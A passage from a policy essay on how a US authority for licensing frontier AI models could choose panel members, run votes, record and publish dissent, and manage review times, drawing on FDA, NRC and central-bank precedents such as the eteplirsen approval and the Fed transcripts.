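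Ties to several companies look less worrying in Pham-Kanter's study, but AI companies own parts of one another. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A member with Google shares may therefore appear tied only to a competitor of Anthropic, but would also gain from Anthropic's success. Ties to several developers may cancel out in a dispute over one application, but not when the panel sets general standards, because all developers could gain from a lenient test.

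Conflict-of-interest rules should also cover members who represent the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose organisations receive money from drug companies. On an AI panel, academics might depend on computing time donated by a developer, and advocacy groups on donors who want development to slow down.

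An expert whose conflict of interest rules out voting can still advise a panel. The FDA's drug committees include an industry representative who takes part in discussions but cannot vote. An AI panel could likewise question a developer's former safety researchers without giving them a vote, and let members without conflicts decide how much to believe.

The members' fields also matter. *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making* studied 37 FDA meetings on heart devices and found that members of the same medical specialty tended to use similar language and vote alike. If a panel had only machine-learning researchers, they would be prone to making the same mistakes as one another, even if none of them had a financial interest.

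Members would need security clearances to read classified reports, which narrows the choice further. Clearances can take months and normally require US citizenship, which many leading AI researchers in the country do not have. Courts also give the executive branch wide freedom to revoke clearances, so a president could cut off a critic's access to classified reports without dismissing them from the panel.

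If only some members had security clearances, the others would be voting without facts that might decide the case. The authority could avoid this by clearing a pool of experts before any application arrives. On questions that depend on secret evidence, only members who have seen it should vote, and the quorum should count only them.

### A panel replaced all at once

Rules about who may serve offer little protection if one official can replace the whole panel. In June 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. He alleged persistent conflicts of interest as his reason and chose the new members himself. The new committee voted to weaken recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns.

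The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He reviewed the new members one by one and suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and votes from three meetings, according to the government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026).

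The government accepted the ruling on the votes but appealed against the ruling on the appointments. It had argued that the judge should block only as many members as necessary to restore balance. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed a judge to block the appointees at all. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that by then the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings.

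The court eventually undid the new committee's votes, but the ruling took nine months and left the country without a working committee. In AI licensing, a developer could publish a model's weights on the advice of a replacement panel long before a court ruled.

Congress could make this harder by specifying the expertise that each seat requires, which would give judges a more definite standard than "balance". It could also limit how many members an official may replace in a year, except for misconduct, and let members stay until qualified successors replace them. Although a court might disagree, *Trump v. Slaughter* may not rule out such limits, because it concerned officials who use executive power and an advisory committee only gives advice.

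### A procedure for the vote

The FDA's guidance supports a process in which members discuss the question, vote simultaneously and then explain their votes. The procedure below adds private estimates before and after the discussion. Mark Burgman and other researchers developed a similar sequence, the IDEA protocol, for questions such as the risk from an invasive species. Staff should settle the wording of each question before the first step so that all members answer the same question.

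1. Each member reads the file alone and writes down the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe under the proposed licence conditions, with the facts that most affected the estimate. Staff collect these and circulate them without names.
2. The panel discusses the evidence. It starts with facts that only one member listed and with the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates. The chair speaks last.
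3. Members privately write down a second estimate. Staff report the median, which one exaggerated figure cannot move far.
4. Members vote on all the questions at once, before they see any results.
5. Each member states their vote and reasons for the record, including what changed their estimate and any condition they would attach to the licence.

Suppose the break-even chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and five members start with estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1.5% and 5%. An immediate vote would approve the model by four to one. The highest estimate comes from a biologist, the only member who noticed a dangerous answer in the test results. Because staff have circulated the estimates, the panel has to ask where the 5% came from. After hearing the explanation, the members revise their estimates to 2.5%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and all five vote to refuse. Under the FDA's old system, the biologist might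 have voted last, after four colleagues had approved the model, and decided that the dangerous answer could not have been so important.

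## Recording and publishing dissent

If the biologist on that five-member panel had failed to persuade the others, the official result might have shown only a four-to-one vote for approval. People outside the room would not have learned that the biologist had found a dangerous answer in the test results. A written dissent preserves that information for the model's next reviewers, and the majority may take more care if it expects others to read the dissent. But publication may also lead members to say less.

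### Dissent by commissioners and committee members

At the NRC, each commissioner marks a vote sheet to approve, disapprove, abstain or not participate, and can add reasons. Under the NRC's *Voting* (2016), the agency's secretary sends each vote to the other commissioners, so they can read an objection before the decision is final. A commissioner can attach separate views to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and colleagues may answer them in the same notice. In contested cases, commissioners must circulate separate views at least three business days before the formal vote, and the majority can postpone the vote to revise its decision or write a reply.

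The NRC's *Commission Voting Records* include individual votes and views going back to 1997. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) for a decision on how the agency inspects reactors shows that three of the five commissioners approved in part and disapproved in part, and that all five added comments.

The agency has since given commissioners less time to write dissents on some of its most important decisions. In August 2026 it adopted the NRC's *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026) for 17 final rules. Commissioners have 10 or 15 business days to vote on each, where the 2016 procedures generally allowed 60 for a final rule. A commissioner with two weeks to read a long rule is likely to write a less thorough dissent, or none. Commissioners also lose the extra day they previously had to respond to a colleague's separate views, though this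 matters little.

A published dissent does not oblige the majority to change its decision. In 2014 the NRC voted four to one against requiring plants to move spent fuel out of crowded cooling pools sooner, and its chair, Allison Macfarlane, wrote a dissent. Two years later a National Academies committee found gaps in the analysis the majority had relied on, but the decision stood.

Expert committees can record a minority's views in the same way. The European Medicines Agency's main committee on human medicines advises the European Commission, which decides whether to authorise a drug. Each EU country appoints one member, and the committee can add up to five experts, for a maximum of 32 votes. Under the agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), members should seek consensus. If they can't reach it, a favourable opinion needs votes from more than half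 of all eligible members, or 17 out of 32, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

Members who disagree must put their reasons in writing. The committee's opinion names these members, and the agency publishes their reasons with its assessment of the drug. However, the rule on divergent positions does not require the majority to reply, and the instruction to seek consensus may lead some doubters to drop their objections before they are recorded.

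### Staff who disagree with their managers

Staff have no vote, but they are often the only people who have worked through the evidence in detail. The NRC has two procedures for them. While a document is still in draft, an employee can use the NRC's non-concurrence process to object to it. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. The directive that the NRC (2023) issued on these opinions sets out the following steps:

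1. The employee describes the agency's position, the reasons for disagreeing with it, and what might happen if the agency does not change it.
2. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the objection. The employee can suggest members, and one of the three should come from that list. The chair is a senior official, normally from another office.
3. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the issues, investigates them and writes a report.
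4. The head of the office that took the original position decides what to do and explains the decision in writing. The panel's report is not binding.
5. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them.

The panel should not consider the employee's motives or qualifications. An employee who wants to remain unnamed can file through a manager, who passes messages back and forth. If staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of a differing opinion, they must enclose the whole case file. These protections are useful, but the official who decides at step four usually runs the office whose work the employee has criticised.

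When a case closes, the employee can ask the agency to release the file, but managers decide whether to do it. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in a differing opinion that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the reactors could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The public learned of this a year later, when the Associated Press obtained the document. The NRC rejected his argument and then released the file.

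In March 2026 the NRC revised both procedures to make them faster. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), employees use them about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. The NRC now aims to settle a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days. Its goal for a differing professional opinion is 11 to 21 business days, down from 135. A new screening tool ranks objections by their importance to safety, and the agency gives more resources to those that rank higher.

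Some of these changes are sensible. Staff assigned to a dispute now work on nothing else until it is settled, and the agency checks whether it has already answered the same objection. Congress had asked for effort in proportion to the safety risk, and *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes nuclear power, also recommended it. But employees often dissent because they think their managers have underrated a danger. If the screening relies on the managers' view of that danger, the objections that most need careful review will be reviewed quickly.

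Records of staff dissent can also help legislators monitor an agency. In September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, wrote to the NRC about its rewriting of nuclear safety rules. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing opinion on the changes, management's replies, and the commissioners' vote sheets (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could ask for these documents because the NRC requires its staff to put objections in writing.

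### The eteplirsen dispute

The FDA's approval of eteplirsen in 2016 is unusually well documented because the agency published much of its internal argument. Sarepta Therapeutics developed the drug for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who have certain mutations. Their muscles lack a protein called dystrophin, and eteplirsen helps the body make a shortened form of it. The main study had only 12 patients. In a later test, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks.

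In April 2016, the FDA's outside panel voted seven to three, with three abstentions, that the company had not shown that the drug worked. It also voted seven to six against the weaker claim that the increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help patients, which would have been enough for accelerated approval.

Most of the agency's own reviewers agreed with the panel. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA's neurology reviewers, statisticians and clinical pharmacologists all thought Sarepta had not provided evidence that the drug was effective at the dose it studied. So did Ellis Unger, who ran the office above the neurology reviewers, and John Jenkins, who ran the office above Unger's. Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them in July and decided to grant accelerated approval.

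Unger's *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016), a 27-page appeal dated 18 July, took the matter outside the drug centre. The FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) includes the report on the appeal that acting chief scientist Luciana Borio sent to Commissioner Robert Califf three weeks later. Unger had asked Califf to review Woodcock's conduct as well as the science. BioPharma Dive reported that senior staff thought Woodcock had involved herself too closely in the review and had a "chilling" effect on debate. The papers also recorded Woodcock's concern that, without approval, Sarepta might not have the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs, though a company's finances have no bearing on whether its drug works.

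Califf let Woodcock's decision stand. He reasoned that a commissioner should overrule a centre director only if the available data could not support the director's decision, and that experts could reasonably disagree about these data. CQ Roll Call reported that he also thought it inappropriate for a political appointee to change the decision. The appeal therefore tested only whether Woodcock's judgement was defensible. A commissioner who defers in this way does not add a second independent judgement, and so does little to correct a mistaken decision that reasonable experts could support.

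Califf circulated his decision in draft, which gave his critics a chance to correct it. According to the Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Unger disputed the draft's claim that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence, and Borio thought it played down how little dystrophin the drug produced. Fortune (2016) reported that the FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September, on condition that Sarepta run a trial to confirm that the drug helped patients.

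The published papers gave doctors and insurers more information than the approval alone would have. In them, Califf called for a correction or retraction of an influential 2013 study of eteplirsen, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. The insurer Anthem soon declined to cover the drug, which cost around $300,000 a year, although the panel's negative votes might have led it to decline even without the papers.

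Later events have favoured the dissenters but have not settled the question. Unger had warned that the approval would set a precedent, and between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved three more drugs of the same type because they raised dystrophin. European regulators refused eteplirsen in 2018. By late 2025, nine years after the approval, the trial meant to confirm its benefit had not produced a result. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of two of the three later drugs had failed to show a significant effect on its main measure, how fast boys could climb four steps. The company blamed disruption from the pandemic. The result adds to the doubt that a small rise in dystrophin helps patients, but the trial did not test eteplirsen itself.

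Recording the objections did not prevent the approval, as with aducanumab five years later, but it did preserve a specific prediction that a trial could check. The FDA weakened this benefit by letting the trial take so long.

### Experiments on real and assigned dissent

Laboratory studies give better evidence that disagreement can improve a decision. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates in a hidden-profile task, with the facts split among the members. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement found the right candidate significantly more often, even when no member initially preferred that candidate, and they succeeded most often when one member did.

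A dissenter who is wrong can still help a group, because people who disagree have to explain themselves and so bring out facts the others lack. In licensing, a commissioner who exaggerates one danger might lead colleagues to look again at test results they had skimmed.

Some organisations try to get this benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. In 2002 Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared this method with genuine disagreement in a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to ask for extra information that supported the option they already preferred. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

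Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion in experiments she published with colleagues in 2001. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced a devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the view privately. In one of the studies, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the position they already held. Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter shows courage by risking the group's disapproval, while everyone knows a devil's advocate is playing a part.

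Assigned dissent may still be better than none. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that people generally made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But an authority would probably gain more by appointing commissioners who really disagree than by appointing like-minded ones and telling one of them to object.

All these experiments tested dissent that group members heard during the discussion. None tested whether recording or publishing the dissent improved the decision. An objection that a member files after the vote can improve the decision only if the majority expected it, as Cross and Tiller think judges do when a colleague might write a dissent.

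### When the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The US Federal Reserve provides the best evidence on publication because its rules changed unexpectedly. Its rate-setting committee had long recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the staff had kept transcripts. The committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, so after that members knew the public could eventually read what they said in meetings.

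In a 2008 study, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings from 1989 to 1997, before and after the change. They recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal during the discussion, and found that members did so less often once they knew about the transcripts. The votes had been public all along, but they left out most of the disagreement. Meade had earlier found that members voiced disagreement with Greenspan about 30% of the time but formally dissented only about 7.5% of the time. Publishing the discussion seems to have reduced the disagreement that members voiced in meetings.

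But the economy was calmer after 1993, which may have left members with less to disagree about. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat addressed this in a 2018 study by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy, but newer members had more to gain or lose from how the public judged them. The researchers used software that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about.

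After 1993, newer members prepared more for the discussion of the economy, covering more topics and citing more figures. When the committee turned to setting interest rates, they engaged less with their colleagues and kept closer to Greenspan's themes. To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how much other members later took up the topics that a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the extra preparation outweighed the conformity. The study did not test whether the committee set interest rates more accurately.

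In 2018, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes reported contrary evidence from a laboratory experiment. When outsiders could observe them, committees whose members cared about appearing competent combined their information less well in both discussion and voting.

Publishing the discussion seems to carry most of the risk, because a member thinking aloud will sometimes be wrong. A written dissent is a considered statement that the member has chosen to make. The Bank of England publishes each member's vote with the decision on interest rates, but since 2015 it has kept each transcript of its decision meetings private for eight years. Members can hold their earlier discussions without a transcript. An AI commission could do much the same, although the experiment by Fehrler and Hughes suggests that publishing individual votes may also have a drawback.

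### Whether dissenters turn out to be right

Central banks vote often enough for researchers to check what happens after a dissent. Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) found that when members of the Bank of England's committee voted for a higher or lower interest rate than the majority, the committee later tended to move rates in that direction. Roman Horváth, Kateřina Šmídková and Jan Zápal found in 2012 that votes helped to predict later decisions in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the UK. In July 2025 two US Federal Reserve governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a rate cut that the other nine voters opposed, and the committee cut rates at its next meeting.

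These results do not show that dissenters persuade their colleagues. In a committee model built by Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia (2014), dissents predicted later decisions even though past dissents had no effect on anyone's vote. The model committee is slow to change rates because a change needs broad support, so the first members to want one dissent before it happens. A later change in the dissenters' direction also does not prove that they were right at the time. In August 2008 one member of the Bank of England's committee voted to cut rates and another voted to raise them, so counting dissents could not have shown who was right. The financial crisis soon proved the first member right.

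European drug opinions would allow a closer comparison with licensing, because each file names the dissenters and each drug builds up a safety record. Researchers could test whether regulators later withdraw or restrict drugs with divergent opinions more often than others, but they have studied this far less than central bank votes.

In theory, dissent should be a very good sign of trouble when members judge independently. If five members are each right 80% of the time, 88% of the commission's mistakes are three-to-two decisions, so an authority that reviewed only its closest votes would re-examine most of its errors. But if all five share one reading of the evidence half the time, most mistakes are unanimous and only 20% are three-to-two decisions, which is why recorded dissent is little help when every test has missed a danger.

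### Choices for an AI authority

The table sets out one way to publish the different records.

| Record | When to publish it | Whether to name people |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners' votes and reasons | With the decision | Yes |
| Minority opinions on the expert committee | With the decision | Yes, unless a member faces a specific threat |
| Staff objections and managers' replies | With the decision | Only if the author agrees |
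| Transcripts of discussions | After about five years | Yes |
| Secret evidence behind an objection | Not at all while it is dangerous; to congressional oversight committees at once | To those committees only |

The authority needs to publish votes and reasons with its decision, because an objection that appears after a developer has released a model's weights comes too late to affect the release. If a developer plans to release the weights, the authority could publish any dissent some weeks before the licence takes effect. Transcripts are different, because delaying them protects members' willingness to think aloud. A five-year delay is long in AI, but members' careers last longer, so a shorter delay could make them more guarded.

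Commissioners hold public power, so the public should know how each one voted. Staff are more exposed, since a manager can damage an employee's career without formally punishing them. Omitting a name may not protect an author, because an authority might employ only two or three virologists, and colleagues could easily guess which of them objected to a biological test's results. The NRC's system of filing through a manager has the same weakness. An AI authority could let an outside body, such as an inspector general, receive objections and publish several together without identifying each author's field.

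A dissent that relies on secret test results should have two parts. The public part would give the member's vote, the licence condition or legal test that the member thinks the model fails, and the member's estimate of the risk. Publishing that one commissioner puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, when the break-even chance is 2%, does not help anyone make a weapon. The sealed part would hold the evidence. A reviewer outside the authority could decide, within a fixed number of days, what goes into the sealed part. The majority should not decide this, because it could hide an embarrassing objection by calling it dangerous. The same reviewer could handle a developer's claims that a dissent reveals trade secrets.

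Protection from retaliation is harder to guarantee. The NRC's directive forbids reprisals and gives employees several places to complain. It was revised partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals and employees' fear of speaking up, so a ban alone had evidently not reassured everyone. Dissent outside official channels is riskier. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticising its leadership, and it later dismissed some of them.

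Federal whistleblower law may not cover ordinary scientific disagreement. It protects employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An evaluator who puts a model's risk at 4% when managers put it at 1% could have trouble proving that the higher estimate counts as such a report. Congress could protect employees who file objections, whatever the merits, and require the authority to justify demoting or dismissing anyone who filed one in the previous two years. This would help staff more than commissioners, whom a president can probably now remove at will.

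A duty to answer dissents would take the least work of these measures and is probably the most useful. The majority should have to read each dissent before the final vote, because people who answer an objection after committing themselves tend to defend what they did. The published decision should then respond to the dissent's main points. The dissenter should also see the reply in draft, as Unger and Borio saw Califf's draft, and be able to add a short note on anything it leaves out. To keep the work manageable, the authority could limit each dissent to a few pages and ask the dissenter to say what evidence would resolve the disagreement.

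In the biologist's case, the majority would have had to explain why the dangerous answer did not matter. If the majority thought the answer was a fluke, the biologist could ask for the test to be repeated, and the authority could make that a condition of the licence.

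## What the added steps cost in time

A committee review, a vote by several commissioners and a written reply to dissenters all take time, but they don't necessarily delay the decision. If staff need 60 days to test a model and the expert committee reads their drafts as they go, the committee adds only the days between the end of testing and its final letter. In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that determines the finishing date. Work that runs alongside it takes money and effort but doesn't push back that date.

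### How long a panel takes

For one kind of application, the FDA's target review time more than doubled if a panel met. In these applications, companies ask the agency to let clinics run a simple medical test without meeting the usual laboratory standards. FDAnews' *New Details Emerge on MDUFA IV Reauthorization Commitments* reported that the agency aimed to finish 90% of stand-alone requests within 150 days if no panel met, and within 320 days if one did. The 170-day gap is between targets rather than measured times. It also can't all be attributed to panels, since the cases that go to them tend to be difficult and would probably have taken longer anyway.

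For new drugs, a panel meeting does not change the target date. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) examined 637 applications and found that the target largely determined how long the first review took. The standard target is ten months, with two more for a new active ingredient and four fewer for a priority drug. Most panels meet well before the target date, and only about 15% of meetings with a vote on approval fall close to it, according to Pink Sheet's *Delayed Advisory Committees Need Not Worry Sponsors Too Much*.

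A panel can still add time indirectly. If its questions lead the company to submit a major new analysis, the FDA can extend its review target by three months. Companies also need time to prepare. FDLI's *PMA Advisory Panels* (2019) describes medical device makers spending months rehearsing presentations and answering mock questions, though they can do much of this while FDA staff review the file.

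The best estimate of the net effect comes from *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011), which used approvals from 1997 to 2006. According to Forrest and colleagues' summary, consulting a panel did not lengthen drug reviews. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the delay, because the FDA tended to consult panels about new active ingredients and politically sensitive drugs, and when it was short of expertise. But Lavertu and Weimer could study delay only for products that the FDA eventually approved, so their estimate omits any product that a company abandoned because of a negative vote.

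In the trade press, Citeline's *US FDA's Breakneck Approval Pace Clashes With Advisory Committee Mandate* takes the opposite view, crediting skipped panels with faster approvals. It notes that the FDA had approved more than 100 new drugs in two years, almost all without a panel. But the drugs that skipped panels may have been the easier ones.

### Reactor reviews and commission votes

Nobody seems to have measured how many days the reactor safety committee adds. The NRC approved NuScale's revised design within ten days of the committee's letter in May 2025, so the last step was short, but the earlier steps may not have been. Two of the six phases in the NRC's schedule for NuScale's first design were for the committee's review, and it is unclear how much staff work had to wait for them.

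A vote by the commissioners can take longer. In December 2023 they authorised Kairos Power to build a test reactor in Tennessee, about four months after the staff finished their last review. For the company's next reactors, in 2024, the same step took just under three months. The company could not start building without the permit, so these months held up the project. But the vote accounts for only part of the wait, because the law required a hearing even though nobody had contested the application, and a single administrator would have had to hold one too.

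Very few studies compare how quickly commissions and single-headed agencies do the same work. Ten of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed used speed as their main measure, but they all concern the FDA, which has one head. The closest comparison comes from the immigration appeals board, where cases subject to the panel target took no longer than those subject to the single-member target. Staffing probably affects speed more than the number of people who vote does. One of the FDA studies, from 2003, found that approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 employees the agency added.

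### When a commission cannot vote at all

A commission that loses its quorum may be unable to decide anything for months. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines between US states, needs three of its five members. On 3 February 2017 its former chair, Norman Bay, resigned, leaving only two. The commission did not regain a quorum until 10 August, 188 days later.

The commissioners prepared for the gap by letting staff handle routine filings, and approved two large pipelines, Rover and Atlantic Sunrise, in the last two days before it. Other pipeline projects had to wait. But by law, a rate change requested by a company takes effect after 60 days if the commission does nothing, so the commissioners gave staff temporary power to suspend new rates or make them subject to refund.

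Dismissals can have the same effect as resignations. On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, leaving it with two members, one short of a quorum. Courts briefly returned her to office, but the board had no lasting quorum until the Senate confirmed two new members in December. Its regional staff could still run union elections, but for most of the year nobody could decide appeals. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lost its quorum in the same week and regained it in October.

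A lost quorum adds little delay when averaged over many applications. If an authority lost its quorum for 188 days once every ten years, about 5% of applications would arrive during the gap and wait an average of 94 days, adding about five days per application overall. But a developer that applied just after the quorum lapsed would wait six months.

Letting the remaining members carry on is risky unless the law clearly allows it. From 2008 to 2010 the labour board's last two members decided almost 600 cases under a delegation from the full board, and the Supreme Court then ruled that they had no power to do so. An AI statute should therefore specify who can suspend a licence, extend a deadline or approve a minor update while there is no quorum. It could also let members whose terms have ended stay until their successors arrive, but that would not help after a resignation or dismissal.

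### Deadlines and drug safety

The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* lists non-binding time frames, firm deadlines and penalties for missing them among the ways Congress can respond to a slow agency. The FDA's drug deadlines date from 1992, when the agency promised to decide most applications on time in return for drug company fees to fund the reviews. Forrest and colleagues cite a 2004 study that credits this programme with cutting average review times by 34%, apart from the effect of the extra money.

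Deadlines also affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals had shown no such peak before the deadlines.

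Researchers and the FDA disagreed about whether hurried approvals were less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems (withdrawals or new boxed warnings), compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA replied that its records of approval times differed from the researchers', and Janet Woodcock, then in charge of drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

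Carpenter corrected the data that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. These are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well.

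The 2012 study extended the analysis, using 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second estimate is very imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

*Time Enough for Safety*, a published reply by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after correcting errors in the data and allowing for other differences between drugs. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but Carpenter had already conceded some errors. Difficult drugs may also take until the deadline to review and cause more trouble later, even if no one rushed the review. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing similar drugs, but they could match drugs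 only on features they had measured.

The evidence that deadlines make decisions bunch together is therefore strong, but the evidence that they make drugs less safe is suggestive at best. Deadlines could plausibly affect safety by reducing consultation with advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go to a panel, and FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they had too little time to consult advisers at the end of a review. An AI authority could reduce the pressure by allowing itself one fixed-length extension, with published reasons, when a committee member identifies a missing test.

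A deadline may do little if the consequences of missing it are weak. MedTech Dive reported that approvals of the highest-risk medical devices took about 599 days on average in the first half of 2026, against a goal of 285.

### Other ways to save time

**Parallel review** lets a committee work from drafts while staff are still testing. Some of that work is wasted when later results change the draft. Members may also form an opinion before the most important test is finished, which is a reason to collect their written estimates only when the file is complete.

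**A default outcome** applies when the authority misses its deadline. Suppose a commission approves 5.8% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example with independent members, but misses its deadline in one case in ten, and the developer may then release the model. The share of dangerous models released rises to 15.2%, so the commission loses about two-thirds of its advantage over an administrator who is wrong 20% of the time. If the default is refusal, late reviews keep one safe model in ten off the market until the authority decides. A default refusal is easier to reverse than a release, but it lets officials block a model they dislike without giving reasons.

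**Delegation** lets staff or one commissioner decide routine cases, such as a small update to a licensed model. The danger is that someone wrongly classifies a case as routine. One useful safeguard is the rule at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that any one member can bring a staff decision made under delegated power before the full commission.

**Emergency suspension** by one official answers the strongest objection to a commission, that it cannot act quickly in a crisis. The SEC names one commissioner as duty officer, who can act alone on urgent business and must then ask the others to affirm the decision. An AI authority could let any commissioner suspend a licence immediately, with the suspension lapsing after 14 days unless a majority confirmed it. No commissioner should be able to grant a licence alone, because a mistaken release, unlike a two-week suspension, may be permanent.

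Even an emergency order may have to give people who rely on the product time to adjust. US law lets the health secretary suspend a drug that poses an imminent hazard before holding a hearing. The secretary first used this power in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The order took effect after 90 days so that patients could change treatment. Hospitals or utilities that relied on an AI model might need a similar period.

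Having one person in charge does not ensure speed either. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration took three days to ground the aircraft, by which time most other countries had done so.

### Thirty days for a frontier model

The reviews in Google's proposal would be much shorter than those for drugs or reactors. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that developers share each frontier model with a standards body "up to 30 days before release". Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The proposal does not specify what happens if the review takes longer. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that the US government had already been pressing developers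 to submit models a month before release.

New drugs approved by the FDA in 2024 took a median of 11.7 months from submission to approval, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. A review of that length would not suit AI. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, at intervals of 75 and 111 days. An 11.7-month review of Opus 4 would still have been under way when Opus 4.5 was ready.

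A 30-day review would not necessarily slow this cycle. If the developer can work on its next model during the review, each release comes up to 30 days later, but the interval between releases stays the same. The developer can also prepare computing capacity and customer support during the review, which shortens the delay.

Applications could wait longer for a review than the review takes. Suppose one team reviews models one at a time, takes 30 days for each, and receives nine applications a year at random times. A standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of 43 days before a review begins. With a second team, the average wait would fall to less than three days. Paying for the second team would save far more time than removing the committee or a few commissioners.

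Thirty days may also be too short to learn much. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that the science of testing frontier models is immature and that a new body should describe its early results as provisional. They would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than one version of a model on one date. This would move some work out of the period before release. But an authority would still need to examine any model with a new dangerous ability, and repeating a test could easily use up the month.

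### When the extra time is worth it

Whether a slower decision is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes it prevents and how much harm each day of delay does. As an illustration, suppose 5% of applications are for dangerous models, a wrongful approval does 1,000 units of harm, and each day of delay does 0.1 unit.

An administrator who wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models causes an average loss of 0.05 × 0.20 × 1,000, or 10 units per application. A commission of five independent members, which wrongly approves 5.8%, causes a loss of 2.9. The commission reduces the loss by 7.1 units, while a 30-day delay adds 3. If the members share one reading of the evidence half the time, they wrongly approve 12.9% and reduce the loss by only about 3.6 units.

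| | Independent members | Reading shared half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per application | 7.1 units | 3.6 units |
| Net result with 30 days' delay | Gain of 4.1 | Gain of 0.6 |
| Net result with 60 days' delay | Gain of 1.1 | Loss of 2.4 |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 71 days | 36 days |

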